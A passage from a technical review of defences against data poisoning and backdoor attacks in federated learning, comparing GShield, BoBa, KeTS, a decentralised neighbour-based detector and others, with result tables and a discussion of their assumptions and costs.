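*GShield* learns a baseline from the first 5 to 15 rounds, which it assumes are free of attackers. In each of these rounds, the server splits the clients into two clusters by the cosine similarity of their final-layer gradients and treats the larger, denser cluster as honest. It records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarities in that cluster. In later rounds, it accepts a client with similarity $s$ only if $|s-\mu|/\sigma$ is below a threshold.

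With $\mu = 0.6$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and a threshold of 2, the server accepts similarities between 0.4 and 0.8. It rejects clients that resemble the others too closely as well as those that differ too much. But Wu and colleagues found that the angles between clients' gradients grow during training, so a baseline from the first few rounds could eventually exclude many honest clients.

The researchers tested GShield against label flipping with 50 clients and non-IID data. The table shows their results with 25% malicious clients, measured as recall on the attacked class (the share of its examples that the final model classifies correctly). The best rival is whichever of Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME did best after five safe rounds.

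| Dataset | Best rival, 5 safe rounds | GShield, 5 | GShield, 10 | GShield, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 (network traffic) | 0.2% | 76.8% | 75.2% | 62.3% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (network traffic) | 59.9% | 83.7% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.8% | 92.3% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| EMNIST digits | 87.3% | 97.9% | 91.9% | 88.4% |

After five attack-free opening rounds, GShield protected the attacked class better than every rival defence, and by a very large margin on CIC-Darknet2020. The paper's text appears to attribute some of these results to the other network dataset. The rivals also had the attack-free rounds, which makes the comparison fair in one important respect. However, it does not include plain averaging under attack, so some of the damage under the rival defences may have come from their rejecting honest clients.

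Surprisingly, more safe rounds did not reliably help GShield. Recall fell on two of the datasets as the safe period grew from 5 rounds to 15. If GShield succeeded because of the quality of its baseline, more clean data should usually have improved its results.

### What the new assumptions cost

Each method replaces the literal claim with a requirement that some deployments cannot meet.

| Method | Main requirement |
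|---|---|
| BoBa | Several honest clients with each class in every round |
| DeepSight | Honest data with more varied labels than poisoned data |
| Output comparison | Clean examples of every class on the server |
| KeTS and STAR-FL | Clients that return often and behave steadily |
| GShield | Opening rounds without attackers |

Clean examples are easy to get for handwritten digits, but much harder for private messages or hospital records. The output comparison drew its examples from the same benchmark datasets as the clients' data. If a server's examples differ from the clients' data, the outputs might be less useful.

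Repeated participation is realistic for 20 hospitals but not for a million phones. If the server picks 1,000 phones at random each round, a given phone returns about once every 1,000 rounds, by which time the shared model has changed completely. Storing one ResNet-18 update for each phone would also take about 45 terabytes.

It is hard to verify that the start of training is free of attacks. An attacker who joins from the start could influence GShield's baseline. The output comparison has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it sets its distance limit in early rounds.

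All of these methods also need to see each client's update, so they conflict with secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that hides individual updates from the server. In a simple version, one client adds a random number to its update and another subtracts the same number, so the server learns the correct total but neither update. Auror and LoMar have the same conflict, so it doesn't come from dropping the assumption. However, some of the newer methods gather more information about clients. BoBa deliberately infers each client's labels, and KeTS keeps updates from earlier rounds. Phan and colleagues have clients add noise to their updates before sharing them, which limits the leakage without hiding individual updates completely.

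*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for networks in which clients exchange models directly, without a central server. Each client searches its neighbours' models for a small image patch that makes them predict one class. Honest clients with skewed data cause false alarms, because their models already tend to predict their most common class. But when different clients search the same model, they find similar patches if it has a backdoor and tend to find unrelated ones if it is honest. A client therefore rejects a neighbour's model only if enough of that neighbour's other neighbours find a matching patch.

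This defence reduced attack success from over 70% to below 7%, and accuracy stayed within five points of that of a defence that was given the attackers' identities. It requires enough honest neighbours around every client, and its main design covers only triggers confined to a small patch.

### Whether dropping the assumption made the difference

None of these studies isolates the effect of dropping the literal claim. LoMar's score never used the claim, so there is nothing to remove. A useful experiment would keep the clients, attacks and scoring rule fixed and change only what the server compares, for example by running LOF once on the raw updates and once on the models' outputs. The output-comparison paper does not include this test, and its comparison with Spectral changes the representation, score and threshold together.

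The closest experiment is by Biswas and colleagues, who removed the cross-check between neighbours from their detector. Attack success stayed low, but accuracy fell sharply as the data became more skewed. This is good evidence that the cross-check prevents false positives, but neither version of the detector relied on the literal claim that updates follow the distribution of the training data.

Comparisons between papers cannot show whether defences without the assumption detect better. The tests of BoBa, the output comparison, KeTS, STAR-FL and GShield do not include Auror or LoMar, and results for defences tested in several papers vary widely. FoolsGold blocked every backdoor on CIFAR-10 in Fereidooni and colleagues' tests, but 71% of attacks succeeded against it in Tabassum and Wu's. The two tests used different clients and attacks, so a defence that beats FoolsGold in one setting may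 not beat it in another. A standardised benchmark for backdoor attacks, such as *BackFed* (2025), would allow a better comparison if it also measured how many honest clients each defence rejects.
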